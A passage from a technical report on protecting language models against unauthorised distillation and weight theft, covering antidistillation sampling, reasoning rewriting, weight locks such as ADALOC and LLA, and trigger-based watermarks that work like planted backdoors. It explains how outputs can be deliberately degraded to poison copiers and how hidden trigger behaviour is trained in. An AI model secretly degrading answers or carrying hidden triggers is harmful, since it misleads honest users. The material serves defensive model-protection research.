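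Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Let φ be the proxy's weights and g the direction in which changing them increases its error on the test fastest. A small training step on x moves the weights in the direction that makes x more likely. The step does harm to the extent that this direction agrees with g. The agreement between two directions is the same whichever one comes first, so the owner can ask the reverse question: if the proxy moves a small distance ε along g, how much more likely does x become? This gives

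H(x) = [ log p(x; φ + εg) − log p(x; φ) ] / ε.

The owner makes a slightly worse copy of the proxy and penalises tokens to which the copy assigns a lower probability than the original does. The owner computes g once, then needs only two runs of the proxy per token to get H(x) for every candidate at once. If the accounting company used a proxy with 3 billion weights alongside its 14-billion-weight model, this would add roughly 2 × 3/14, or 43%, to the computation per token.

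#### One token with numbers

Suppose the support model is explaining an employee's pay and has written "Gross pay is $2,000 and the tax is $300, so we". For brevity, we assume that only three tokens can follow, τ = 1 and ε = 0.01. The probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Teacher, normally | Proxy | Worsened proxy | Harm H | Teacher with λ = 0.5 | Teacher with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
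| subtract | 60% | 50% | 49% | −2.02 | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| deduct | 39% | 30% | 30.3% | 1.00 | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| add | 1% | 20% | 20.7% | 3.44 | 6.1% | 21.6% |

For "subtract", the harm is log(0.49/0.50)/0.01 ≈ −2.02. The negative value means the token helps a student, so the method makes it rarer. With λ = 0.5, its weight is 0.60 × e^(0.5 × −2.02) ≈ 0.218. The weights of "deduct" and "add" are about 0.641 and 0.056, so the total, Z, is about 0.916. The new probability of "subtract" is 0.218/0.916, or about 24%.

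The model now usually writes "deduct", which is just as correct. "Add" is wrong and has the highest harm score, but it remains uncommon because the teacher's own probability for it is low. If the company doubles λ to protect the model better, "add" appears more than a fifth of the time. A reply contains hundreds of such choices, so even small increases in the probability of a wrong word can ruin it.

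#### What happened to the teacher and the student

Savani and colleagues tested a teacher with 7 billion weights, using a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The proxy and the student came from different families, so the test covered the case where the owner doesn't know which model the copier is using. The teacher could still answer 70% of questions correctly while producing reasoning that made the student less accurate than before it trained on that reasoning. When the researchers instead made the teacher's writing more random by raising the temperature, its accuracy had to fall to 20% to harm the student as much.

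The altered reasoning can look strange. At a mild setting, where the teacher's accuracy was 82%, its work on a word problem was readable apart from slips such as writing 1,000 for 100. At a stronger setting, where accuracy was about 71%, the teacher was given a question about the sale of paintings. It repeated the word "fiber" and wrote that its main role was to provide a type of web request, then gave the right answer.

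Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths, which reduced a small teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. All three settings harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered reasoning, and better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, essentially because the teacher had become very inaccurate. The researchers think even a 10% loss would be too much for most providers to accept.

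Newer methods try to make the altered text look normal. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling can leave the final answer correct while filling the reasoning with meaningless tokens and a mixture of languages. Its method, CALA, also adjusts the token probabilities but aims to keep the reasoning fluent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) builds on the finding that a few sentences in a piece of reasoning have an unusually large influence on the rest. It reports that its altered reasoning stays coherent and still makes students trained on it worse. Cleaner text would remove much of the harm to readers, but the objection about reinforcement learning would still apply.

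### Rewriting the reasoning before anyone sees it

The owner can also let the model reason normally and have a second model rewrite the result. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving the rewriter plain-language instructions. One model proposed the instructions, and the researchers scored each by training small proxy students on the rewritten text and measuring how much accuracy the students lost. The researchers then gave the scores to the proposing model, which suggested better instructions.

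The best instructions reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems. More capable students lost more accuracy. The answers users saw became more accurate, by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other, because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

On these figures, rewriting is clearly better than antidistillation sampling, which harmed students less and the teacher more in the same comparison. But the rewriter had about 120 billion weights, and the teacher had only 7 billion. A frontier developer has no stronger model to correct its best one, so it shouldn't expect rewriting to improve its answers. The accounting company could use a larger open model as its rewriter, but would then pay to run two models for every reply.

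Researchers disagree about whether a copier could undo the changes. Javaheri and colleagues expect defences that disguise text to be fragile, because rephrasing often destroys subtle patterns. Ma and colleagues found that rephrasing made their student models even worse. However, they used a paraphrasing tool from 2021 that tended to destroy the structure of the reasoning, and a modern language model might do better. They also focused on students trained directly on the text, so their results don't show whether the harm would last through reinforcement learning.

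A copier can also discard the rewritten reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that their reconstruction works from answers and summaries, so changes to the reasoning make no difference as long as the answers are correct. Rewriting the reasoning therefore helps the owner little if the same reply includes an honest summary. Without the summary, the copier has only the answer, and training on answers alone taught the small models very little in the R1 experiment.

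Hiding the reasoning is simpler than either method of altering it. It needs no proxy or second model, and it can't introduce errors. But the answer is still visible, and it often contains a short solution. For example, a customer who asks how to correct a payroll return needs the steps, and someone copying the model can train on the same steps.

### What honest customers lose

If 90% of the support model's 40,000 weekly answers are correct, a 10% relative loss in accuracy lowers that to 81%, which adds 3,600 wrong answers a week. The company would give all its customers worse advice to hinder the two accounts in 4,000 that are copying the model. This would be hard to justify for a product that people use to pay their staff and taxes.

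The company could alter replies only for suspicious accounts, as the US agencies' advisory recommends. CyberInsider reports that the recommendation applies when the provider has high confidence. That condition matters because about 40 of the 42 accounts that the small company's detector flagged were honest.

If the changes are secret, a bookkeeping firm among those 40 customers may miscalculate a client's tax and be liable for the mistake. Copiers are more likely than honest customers to notice the changes, because CyberInsider says the advisory describes systems copiers use to detect altered or degraded answers.

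Restricting answers openly is usually better than doing it secretly. The company could tell customers with flagged accounts that explanations will be temporarily shorter, and give them a number to call. This would alert anyone copying the model that the company suspects them, but honest customers would still get correct answers and could call to have the restriction lifted.

Hiding or altering reasoning also removes a way to check answers. Suppose the support model gives a tax of $340 and its reasoning applies last year's threshold. A bookkeeper who reads the reasoning can see the mistake, but would have to repeat the calculation to find it if shown only "$340". Rewritten reasoning may be worse than none for checking answers, because fluent text that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can make a wrong answer look well supported. The company can partly make up for this by showing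 facts that customers can check, such as the tax year, the rate and the official page the answer relies on.

In some subjects, refusing to answer barely affects most users. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards against cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped a rival from copying the model's abilities in that field. The accounting company has no such subject, because its customers pay for help with payroll and tax. It could still refuse to explain how the model grades other answers, since few customers would miss those explanations.

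### When the model changes every week

The owner has to aim antidistillation sampling at particular skills, because the method uses a chosen test to measure harm to the copy. If Monday's update teaches the support model about a new tax form and the test has no questions on it, the method isn't designed to protect that new knowledge. The engineers would have to add questions, recompute g and check which λ keeps the new version accurate enough.

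Instructions for rewriting may last longer because the rewriter works on text and doesn't use the teacher's weights. Engineers would still have to train new proxy students to test whether the instructions protect new material, which is slow for a weekly update and probably impractical for a model that changes every five hours. Hiding reasoning and withholding probabilities require almost no adjustment between versions.

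A copier who repeats old questions after each update may also be able to infer what the model has learned from how its answers change. If a ticket's probability for payroll rises from 62% to 91%, the update probably taught the model something about similar tickets, even though the department stays the same. Text is a noisier signal because two replies from the same version also differ by chance, so the copier would have to repeat each question several times. This is an inference, because none of the experiments above compared successive versions of a model, and it's unclear how much a copier would gain. This risk is another reason to withhold the probabilities.

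A company that trains on its own conversations also risks poisoning its own model. If Monday's training tickets include replies written with antidistillation sampling, those replies could harm the support model the way they are meant to harm a copy. The engineers can't recover the normal replies, because the method changes each token as the model writes and no unaltered version exists. They would have to leave those conversations out or generate the replies again. If the company uses rewriting instead, it can store the original text separately and train on that.

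## Locking a model so that a stolen copy does not work

Some customers won't send their payroll data to another company's servers. If the accounting company installs the support model on those customers' computers instead, anyone who can copy files from those computers can take the weights. Phone apps that contain a model have the same problem. *CoreLocker*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, cites a study of 1,468 mobile apps in which 41% failed to protect their models from this kind of copying.

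A lock is meant to make a stolen copy of a model useless to anyone without the key. Researchers designed most published locks for models that never change.

### Keys applied to inputs

One kind of lock requires a key in each input. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, trained image classifiers with such a lock. They stamped the key, a small pattern of bright pixels, on half of the training images and kept the correct labels for those. They left the other half unstamped and gave those images wrong labels. The trained network classifies an image correctly only if the image carries the pattern.

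On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network got 89.8% right. The locked network got 89.5% with the pattern and 10.2% without it, which is no better than guessing. The method was less reliable on traffic signs. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the locked network still recognised 49% of signs without the pattern.

Another version replaced each label with the next one in the list, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the pattern fell to about 1.5%. This lock is weaker despite the lower accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, so a network that is right only 1.5% of the time has usually recognised the picture and then named the next class. A thief who notices this can recover the correct answers by moving each one back by one. An owner should therefore aim for the accuracy of guessing, not the lowest possible accuracy.

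Every authorised user of a key-locked model knows the key and can pass it on. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) list this in *Locket* as a weakness of password-locked language models, which perform a task properly only if the prompt contains a password. Their alternative uses add-on modules that make a hosted model refuse subjects the customer hasn't paid for. It refused every request for a locked subject, and attacks on it succeeded less than 5% of the time. But it is designed to restrict customers who use the model through the provider's servers, not to stop a stolen weight file from working.

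Changing an input key requires retraining the model. Weekly updates can also make a model forget a lock that it learned in training. If every ticket in the Monday run carries the password, the run no longer trains the model to fail without it.

### Keys written into weights

The key can also consist of changes to the weights. *Deep-Lock* (2020) encrypts every weight. One master key generates a separate key for each weight, and the model predicts correctly only if the user supplies the right master key or a security chip holds it. *AdvParams* (2021) alters only selected weights, and their positions and the amounts added to them form the key. These changes reduced accuracy on three image datasets by 80.65% to 87.91%. *NNSplitter* (2023) keeps the altered weights within the model's normal range, so a thief can't find them by looking for unusual values.

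CoreLocker locks a model by setting the most influential 5% of its weights to zero and storing their original values as the key. On CIFAR-100, this reduced accuracy to 1%, which is no better than guessing at random among the 100 classes. An owner can also set fewer weights to zero and give away the weakened model as a free version.

Large language models are harder to lock because they have a lot of spare capacity. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which removing a quarter of the layers of Llama 2 13B lowered its performance only slightly. Disturbing a few randomly chosen neurons, the small units that make up a network, therefore does little harm.

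LLA instead targets neurons that produce a few abnormally large values on which these models depend heavily. It mixes those values together, so that no single neuron matters too much, and then shuffles them in groups of 16. A small circuit in the AI chip restores the order if the chip holds the right key. A key of 7,168 bits, less than a kilobyte, is enough for 2,048 neurons.

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models with about 4 to 8 billion weights. With 8,192 protected neurons, the best attack returned at most 38% of them to their original places. With 256, it returned up to 86%. Each attack ran for at most two hours on one graphics card, and a thief could use far more time and hardware. The same kind of attack recovered one model's entire key when the lock flipped the signs of values instead of shuffling them. LLA also needs chips with the extra circuit, so the accounting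 company couldn't use it on its customers' existing computers.

### Models that work only on authorised data

Developers can also lock a model without a key, by making it fail on the wrong kind of data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Say No to Freeloader*, distinguish between who may use a model and where they may use it. Earlier researchers proposed non-transferable learning, which keeps a model accurate on authorised data but makes it inaccurate on other data for the same task. Such a model might, for example, read scans from one manufacturer's machines but fail on scans from another's.

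Their own method separates the content of an image from its style, such as lighting and texture. If f is the set of numbers that a network computes from an image, with mean μ and spread σ, the content is

(f − μ) / σ.

The mean and spread represent the style. The researchers give the content of unauthorised images the style of authorised ones and train the model to fail on both the blends and the unauthorised images. The model then works only in a narrow region around the authorised data. They also offer a version for owners who can't predict what data a thief will have.

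Training a model to fail on unauthorised data suits a manufacturer that wants its model to work only with its own machines. It is a poor defence against a thief who has authorised data or can make other data resemble it. For example, a rival could rewrite its tickets in the accounting company's format. Continual learning adds another difficulty, because the range of authorised data can change. If the company starts selling in Canada, its engineers have to teach the model to handle Canadian tickets, which they had previously trained it to fail on.

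### How an ordinary update undoes a lock

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce its errors. A locked model makes many errors, so fine-tuning it on good data repairs the damage done by the lock while teaching the model anything new. This doesn't require recovering the original weights, because other values can also work.

The owner of a model locked this way can update it in two ways. Training the locked copy weakens the lock. Training the unlocked original and locking it again preserves the protection, but every user then needs a new key and a new copy of the whole file.

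*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), by much of the team behind CoreLocker, measured how badly the locks fail after fine-tuning. The team locked ResNet-152, an image network, with a key made for handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned the locked network on other images and tested it without the key. Their own lock, ADALOC, restricts which weights an update may change.

| Lock | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
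|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| ADALOC | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The update had almost erased the AdvParams lock. On CIFAR-100 the network scored 87.01% without the key and 87.35% with it.

These figures compare how much of each lock remains after its owner's update, not how well the locks resist a thief. The earlier locks went through training that could change any weight, while ADALOC's figures come from a network in which only the key had changed, and the researchers had then removed the key. A thief can train every weight in a stolen ADALOC network, which the researchers tested separately.

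### How ADALOC works

Let θ* stand for the original weights and S for the positions of the protected ones. The key is the list of those positions with their values:

κ* = { (i, θ*ᵢ) : i is in S }.

The owner uses it as follows:

1. In each layer, add up the absolute values of each neuron's weights. In an image network, do the same for each filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture.
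2. Rank the neurons or filters by these sums and put the top 5% in S.
3. To lock the model, save the weights in S as the key and replace them with zeros.
4. To update it, put the key back and train only the weights in S.
5. Save the new values as the new key and replace them with zeros again.
6. To unlock the model, an authorised user writes the latest key into the locked file.

For example, the absolute values of the weights sum to 2.5 for a neuron with weights 0.9, −1.2 and 0.4, and to 0.6 for one with weights 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. If only one of the two can be in the key, ADALOC picks the first. The ranking requires no training data.

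The update in step 4 is ordinary training with one restriction. Given n examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, the owner looks for weights θ̃ that minimise the average error

(1/n) × Σ loss( f(x; θ̃), y ), subject to θ̃ⱼ = θ*ⱼ for every j outside S,

where f(x; θ̃) is the model's answer. The locked file contains only zeros and weights that never change, so it stays identical after every update. Someone who steals it in week 104 gets exactly what a thief would have got in week 1.

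Large weights are a sensible choice for both purposes because removing them does the most damage, and fine-tuning changed them the most in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### What the tests found

The main experiments used six networks, three image benchmarks and three text benchmarks. On images, training only the key worked about as well as training the whole network. ResNet-152 reached 88.88% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.35% after full fine-tuning, and fell to 1.00% without the key. It reached only 28.57% when the researchers trained a random 5% of neurons instead. The best result was 98.92% on images of 102 kinds of flower, where guessing would give about 1%.

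The text results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On SST-2, a test of whether a model can tell if a film review is positive, key-only training scored one to two percentage points lower than full fine-tuning across the three language networks. On TweetEval, a set of social media posts, it scored between 1.6 and 8.3 points lower. Key-only training did slightly better on QNLI, a yes-or-no task about whether a passage answers a question, but full fine-tuning scored only about 61%. That gain means little, because BERT, one of the networks tested, normally gets about 90% on QNLI.

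All these models choose from a fixed list of answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to models that write text, whose abilities may be spread more widely across the weights. The accounting company's model writes replies, so nobody has shown that ADALOC would work on it. Li and colleagues' evidence about spare capacity is another reason to doubt that it would.

### What the theory proves

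Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a locked model is useless. It concerns variance, a measure of how widely values spread. For a simple network with L layers of N neurons each, the main term in their upper limit on the variance of the output is

‖x‖² × (B²N)ᴸ × Var(W₁) × … × Var(W_L).

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the input, B limits how steeply a neuron's output can rise, and Var(W₁) is the variance of the weights in the first layer. If the owner removes the largest fraction α of each layer's weights, those weights account for at least a fraction α of the layer's variance. Each factor therefore shrinks to at most 1 − α of its old value, and the whole product to at most (1 − α)ᴸ. With α = 0.05 and 50 layers, this is

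0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

The bound doesn't prove the researchers' conclusion that removing the key pushes the network towards giving the same output for every input. Suppose the support model scores a ticket 4 for payroll, 2 for tax and 1 for pensions. Reducing the variance to 0.08 of its value multiplies typical scores by about √0.08, or 0.28, so the scores become 1.12, 0.56 and 0.28. Payroll still scores highest, so the model sends the ticket to the same department. Its confidence falls from 84% to about 50%, but its accuracy is unchanged.

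The variance in the theorem is also taken over random draws of the weights for one fixed input, so it doesn't measure whether one trained network can tell different inputs apart. The same factor would apply on average if someone removed a random 5% of the weights, although doing that usually causes much less damage. Many modern networks also rescale the values between layers, which can reverse a uniform shrinkage.

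The low accuracy in the experiments probably comes from damage to particular features, which the bound doesn't describe. An owner who wants to know whether a lock works on another model has to test it there.

Two further theorems concern updates. They guarantee that a key-only model's outputs will differ from a fully trained model's by at most ε if the two sets of weights are close enough. The permitted distance is

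ε / (Bᴸ⁻¹ × Tᴸ⁻¹ × X),

where T limits how much any layer can magnify its input and X limits the size of the model's input. In tests on two older image networks, the actual distance was between 50% and 90% of the permitted one, and accuracy stayed within 2% of full fine-tuning. The guarantee depends heavily on T, though. If each layer of a 50-layer network can magnify its input by 1.1, the permitted distance is more than 100 times smaller than if T were 1.

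### What a thief can do with the locked file

Wang and colleagues let an attacker fine-tune the locked network with up to 20% of the relevant data. The attacker reached at most 28.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. Authorised users got about 90% on all three datasets.

These numbers are suspiciously low. A fifth of Fashion-MNIST's training set is 12,000 images, and a simple classifier trained from scratch on that many usually gets about 80% right. A thief with that much data would do better to train a new model than to use this attack on the stolen one, so the attack can't have been close to the best available. Tests of other defences against fine-tuning have also given very different results after small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training data. The 28.3% is therefore the result of one attack and doesn't show the most a thief could recover.

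The paper repeats a claim that breaking such a lock would take a supercomputer millions of years. That may be true if the thief has to guess every missing weight exactly, but the thief only needs weights that make the model work.

The researchers report no new tests of pruning or distillation and rely instead on their earlier analysis of CoreLocker. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, which can help against a lock that adds harmful values. It can't restore missing values, so resistance to pruning is plausible.

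Distillation is a more serious threat. A thief with both the locked file and a customer account can train the missing 5% on the live model's answers. This should take fewer answers than building a substitute from scratch, because the other 95% is already in place, though nobody appears to have measured how many fewer. Li and colleagues admit that LLA has a similar weakness, because an attacker with enough computing power could use distillation to replace the whole protected block.

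The lock is also weaker if the model started from public weights, as the accounting company's did, because a thief can replace the zeros with the values at the same positions in the public file.

How much a thief gains by filling the gaps with public values depends on when the company applied the lock. If the company adopted ADALOC before any private training, the other 95% is still identical to the public file, so the thief ends up with only the public model. If it locked the model only after two years of ordinary updates, the unlocked 95% contains much of what the model learned, and the repair might restore a good part of it. An owner who plans to use such a lock should therefore apply it before private training begins and include this repair in any test.

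### How large the key is

For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, 5% comes to

70 × 10⁹ × 0.05 × 2 bytes = 7 GB.

The true figure may be higher, because ADALOC's selection procedure also removes the weights that connect each chosen neuron to the next layer. If those weights are part of the key, the share is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the key is nearly 14 GB.

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the key in an enclave. Only the key's values need to be secret, since the zeros in the locked file already reveal their positions. Enclaves on phones and similar devices typically offer about 10 MB of secure memory, which holds 5 million two-byte values, enough for 5% of a model with 100 million weights. A 7 GB key is 700 times too large, so ADALOC in its present form can protect only small models on such devices. Server enclaves can be much larger.

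The support model's key would take up 1.4 GB. If the company relocked the whole 28 GB model every week and sent it to 200 customer installations, it would send about 580 terabytes over two years. Sending only new keys would reduce this to about 29 terabytes. If the model ran only on the company's own three servers, relocking it every week would be easy and wouldn't restrict what the engineers could train.

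A smaller key is also easier to steal. If the company applied the lock before any private training, a thief needs only the 1.4 GB key and a free download to have the whole model. With outgoing data limited to one megabit per second, copying the key takes about three hours, compared with 2.6 days for the full weights.

The owner could instead use ordinary encryption. A 32-byte key can encrypt all 28 GB of the model, and a thief without the key gets nothing to fine-tune or repair. However, the computer has to decrypt the whole model before running it. If an enclave has enough secure memory to hold the model, encryption is simpler and stronger than a lock. A lock is worth considering when the enclave is too small, or when the owner wants to give away a weakened version of the model.

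### Whether the key has room for years of learning

The claim that ADALOC suits continual learning rests mostly on its design. The published experiments adapt a network to one new dataset at a time and include no long series of updates. The lock should keep working through such a series because the frozen weights never change, but it's less clear that the model can keep learning.

The support model would have to fit 104 weeks of lessons into the same 700 million weights. The experiments suggest that harder material needs a larger key. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, one network learned well with as little as 1% of its neurons. With CIFAR-100, another needed 5% and did much worse with 1% to 4%. Two years of payroll, tax and pension questions could well need more than 5%.

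One of the paper's arguments also weakens as updates accumulate. Wang and colleagues say that the frozen weights add nothing to the distance in their theorems because those weights don't move. But the theorems measure the distance to a fully trained model, in which those weights would have moved. The difference may be negligible after one small update, but it could be large after 104.

ADALOC may also make a model forget older skills, because it puts all new learning into the most influential neurons, on which those skills probably depend. In Guo and colleagues' image network, by contrast, the units that mattered for the first task barely changed. ADALOC freezes the remaining weights, but they may be of little use if the neurons that rely on them have changed.

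The company could test key-only training before committing to it. Using its old tickets and checkpoints, it could repeat the two years of updates with key-only training and compare the result with the real model on old and new questions. If the gap became too large after a year, for example, the company could train all the weights once a year, choose a new key and redistribute the file. In the other 51 weeks it would send only keys.

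### What stops an authorised user from copying the model

On a computer without an enclave, the lock doesn't stop the customer's administrator from writing the key into the model file once and saving a copy that no longer needs a key.

An enclave that holds the entire model prevents this as long as the hardware is secure. If only the key fits inside, the computer has to pass intermediate results between the enclave and ordinary memory. A customer who records enough of these results may be able to work out the protected weights, because each layer's arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition. Wang and colleagues assume that the enclave's contents stay secret and do not analyze attacks on it.

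The company should therefore decide which customers need a local copy. A customer whose only objection is to sending names and salaries over the internet might accept a hosted model if the software removed those details first.

### What revocation can mean

The company will eventually want to withdraw a customer's access, perhaps because the customer has stopped paying or has passed the model to a rival. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains that this is difficult with a local copy because someone who has shared information can't later take it back. A provider that hosts the model can close the customer's account.

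| What the former customer has | What the company can do | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| The locked file only | Withhold the key | Nothing useful, if the lock holds |
| The key inside an enclave that the customer can't open | Let the permission expire | Nothing after the expiry date, if the hardware is secure |
| A readable key or an unlocked copy | Withhold later keys and rely on the contract | That week's version, for as long as the customer keeps it |

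Withholding future keys helps somewhat when a model changes every week, because a customer who leaves in week 80 misses the next 24 updates. But if private knowledge loses 5% of its value a month, as in the earlier example, the old copy still has 54% of that value after a year.

As Wang and colleagues say, changing the key after each update stops anyone from using an exposed key to unlock later versions, but the exposed key still unlocks its own version. ADALOC's locked file never changes, so applying the week-80 key to the week-104 file restores the week-80 model. The researchers leave proper key revocation to future work.

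The company has more control if the permission to unlock the model expires. Shevlane mentions time-limited licence keys but warns that they are likely to be less secure than controls on a hosted model. The enclave could renew its permission from the company's server every week and stop unlocking the model after 14 days without renewal. It would need a clock that the customer can't set back. The company would also have to accept that a paying customer whose connection fails for three weeks loses payroll help.

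Permission can cover only part of a model. *SECNEURON* (2025) encrypts groups of neurons in a language model that runs on the user's own device. The owner can switch particular tasks on or off by exchanging keys, without sending the model again. The accounting company could use a similar method to withdraw pension advice from a customer who stops paying for it, although a customer who had already saved the decrypted neurons would keep them.

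A former customer can also keep an unlocked copy up to date by training it on new tickets. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) uses "locking" to mean a defence against this. The model runs normally for everyone but is harder to train further. The method, DLR-Lock, replaces certain blocks of the network with deeper stacks of smaller layers that imitate them. Training these stacks takes more memory and computation, and is less stable.

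The company could keep the original blocks for its own Monday updates, but it would have to convert each new version before sending it out. Honest customers who want to adapt the model to their business would also have to do the same extra work as a thief.

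## Embedding a watermark that survives updates

Once a rival has an unlocked copy of the support model, the accounting company can't switch that copy off, but it can still try to prove where the copy came from. A model has traits that can identify it without a watermark, but proof is easier if the engineers embedded one before the theft. They can write a secret pattern into the weights or train the model to give chosen answers to secret questions. Both kinds of watermark are stored in the weights, which training changes every Monday.

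### A pattern written into the weights

According to *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025), the first watermark for neural networks, published by Uchida and colleagues in 2017, was a pattern of this kind. In a typical version, the owner chooses a string of secret bits, a group of weights to hold them, and a table of random numbers with one column for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching number in that bit's column and adds the results. A positive total counts as 1 and a negative total as 0.

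Suppose three of the weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and the column contains 1, −1 and 2. The total is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the bit is 1. In a model without the watermark, about half the bits would be right by chance. The owner embeds the pattern by training the model to minimise

task error + λ × pattern error,

where the pattern error is high if totals have the wrong sign, and λ sets how much the pattern counts. A pattern may need only 256 bits, and a language model has billions of weights, so there is usually room for it without much loss of accuracy.

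If an update changes the three weights to 0.1, −0.4 and 0, the total falls to 0.5 and the bit is still 1. The owner should record the totals as well as the bits, because a total can shrink for months before the bit flips.

The owner has to keep the bits, the table and the choice of weights secret, because a thief who has them knows what to train away. Checking a suspect model also requires access to its weights. If a rival runs the copy only on its own servers, the owner would probably need a court to order an inspection by a neutral expert. The watermark doesn't carry over to a substitute built through extraction, because the copier trains a different set of weights.

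### Secret questions with chosen answers

The other main design needs only the suspect model's answers. Adi and colleagues introduced it in 2018 by training image classifiers to give chosen labels to a secret set of abstract pictures, called triggers. Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor and usually treat it as sabotage, but here the owner uses it as evidence.

Suppose the support model sorts tickets into ten departments. A program uses a secret key to generate 50 nonsense tickets and picks a department at random for each. The engineers mix these tickets into the training data, and the model learns their assigned departments along with those of the real tickets.

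*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) embedded 50 triggers by repeating them until they added about 1% to the training data. At that rate, the company would add eight copies of each trigger to its 40,000 training tickets. The paper tested small classifiers that store each class as one long list of numbers, and compared them with ordinary neural networks. Two of the three types of classifier learned nearly all the triggers and lost at most 0.58 percentage points of accuracy on average. The third type, which goes through the data only once, did no better than chance on the triggers.

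The owner needs to store only the key, because the program can regenerate the triggers and answers from it. Before deploying the model, the owner sends a hash of the key to a timestamping service. Nobody can work out the key from the hash, but the owner can later reveal the key and show that it existed on that date.

To check a suspected rival, the company opens a customer account with it, sends the 50 trigger tickets and counts how many get the chosen answers. The rival may record these tickets and later block them or train its model to answer them differently, so the company should mix them with ordinary tickets and hold some back for a court-appointed expert.

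### How many matches are enough

An unrelated model will give a few of the chosen answers by luck. With ten departments, each trigger has a one-in-ten chance of matching, so we'd expect five matches out of 50. The probability of at least m matches is

P(m or more) = Σ C(50, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ʲ, for j from m to 50,

where C(50, j) is the number of ways to choose which j triggers match.

| Matches out of 50 | Chance that an unrelated model does at least as well |
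|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 11 | 9 in 1,000 |
| 12 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 14 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 15 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 2 in 100 million |

Suppose the suspect model gives 20 matches today, then loses eight of them when the rival updates it. The remaining 12 pass a test that allows one false alarm in 100, which requires 11 matches, but fail a stricter test that allows one in 1,000, which requires 14. The chance of getting that many matches by coincidence has risen more than 100,000-fold, and the rival's lawyers can now reasonably dispute a claim that was close to certain.

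Twelve matches are even weaker evidence if the company has tested many models. Among 300 unrelated models, about one would reach 12 matches by chance. Testing one suspect with many keys causes the same problem. If the company gave each of its 105 versions a different key and tried them all, an unrelated model would reach 12 matches with at least one key about 29% of the time. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 1%, the company would have to require 15 matches.

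With more triggers, the same match rate is much less likely to be a coincidence. Twelve matches out of 50 is 24%. At that rate, 200 triggers would give 48 matches, and the chance of getting that many by coincidence would be about 1 in 100 million.

The calculation depends on the key's answers being random. Even if the suspect sends all nonsense tickets to payroll, each random answer still has a one-in-ten chance of being payroll. Poursiami and colleagues checked this by running 36,000 tests on each dataset with keys that didn't belong to the model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 0.925% of these tests reached 11 matches, compared with a predicted 0.935%. The same test requires fewer matches when there are more possible answers, falling from 16 with six classes to seven with 26.

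### Why updates erode triggers

Real tickets about payroll keep arriving, so each update trains the model on them again. The Monday data contains nothing like the triggers unless the engineers add them again, so training can change the weights that hold the model's answers to the triggers. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task (the new tickets) can erase an old one (the triggers).

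Small losses add up over many updates, and the company can't know the rate of loss in advance. If each update erased 1% of the remaining triggers, about 18 of the 50 would be left after 104 updates. Chance matches on the erased triggers would add about three, for a total of about 21. If each update erased 2%, only about six triggers would remain, and the total would be about ten or eleven matches, too few for a convincing claim.

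Ngo and colleagues measured how long triggers last in two kinds of image network. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs and five ways of embedding a watermark:

- Adi and colleagues' original method;
- ROWBACK, which spreads the watermark across the network's layers;
- a "certified" method, which trains the watermark to withstand small changes to the weights;
- entangled watermarks (EWE), which tie the triggers to features that the main task uses;
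- adversarial parametric perturbation (APP), which also trains against nearby versions of the model that have lost the watermark.

For each test, the researchers embedded 200 triggers. Some were photographs with added noise or text, some contained small changes designed to mislead a classifier, and some were unrelated pictures of house numbers. The researchers then trained the networks further on new photographs at three learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step.

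All five watermarks eroded. ROWBACK usually lost the most, but no method was consistently the best. APP held up well in one kind of network, a vision transformer, when the learning rate was low. An owner therefore can't pick a method from this study and assume it will last.

Triggers that all shared one chosen answer mostly lasted longer than triggers with different answers, probably because a single answer is easier to learn. But a single answer is weaker evidence, because a suspect model that sends all nonsense tickets to payroll would match every trigger whose chosen answer was payroll, even if it had nothing to do with the company. The binomial calculation therefore no longer applies, and the owner has to compare the suspect model with several unrelated models instead.

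### Restoring a faded watermark

Ngo and colleagues also found that a watermark can come back without further training on the triggers. After the watermark had faded, they trained the network again on the original photographs for 30 passes. At the lowest learning rate, this recovered at least part of the watermark for noisy, misleading and unrelated triggers, and some noisy triggers returned to 100%.

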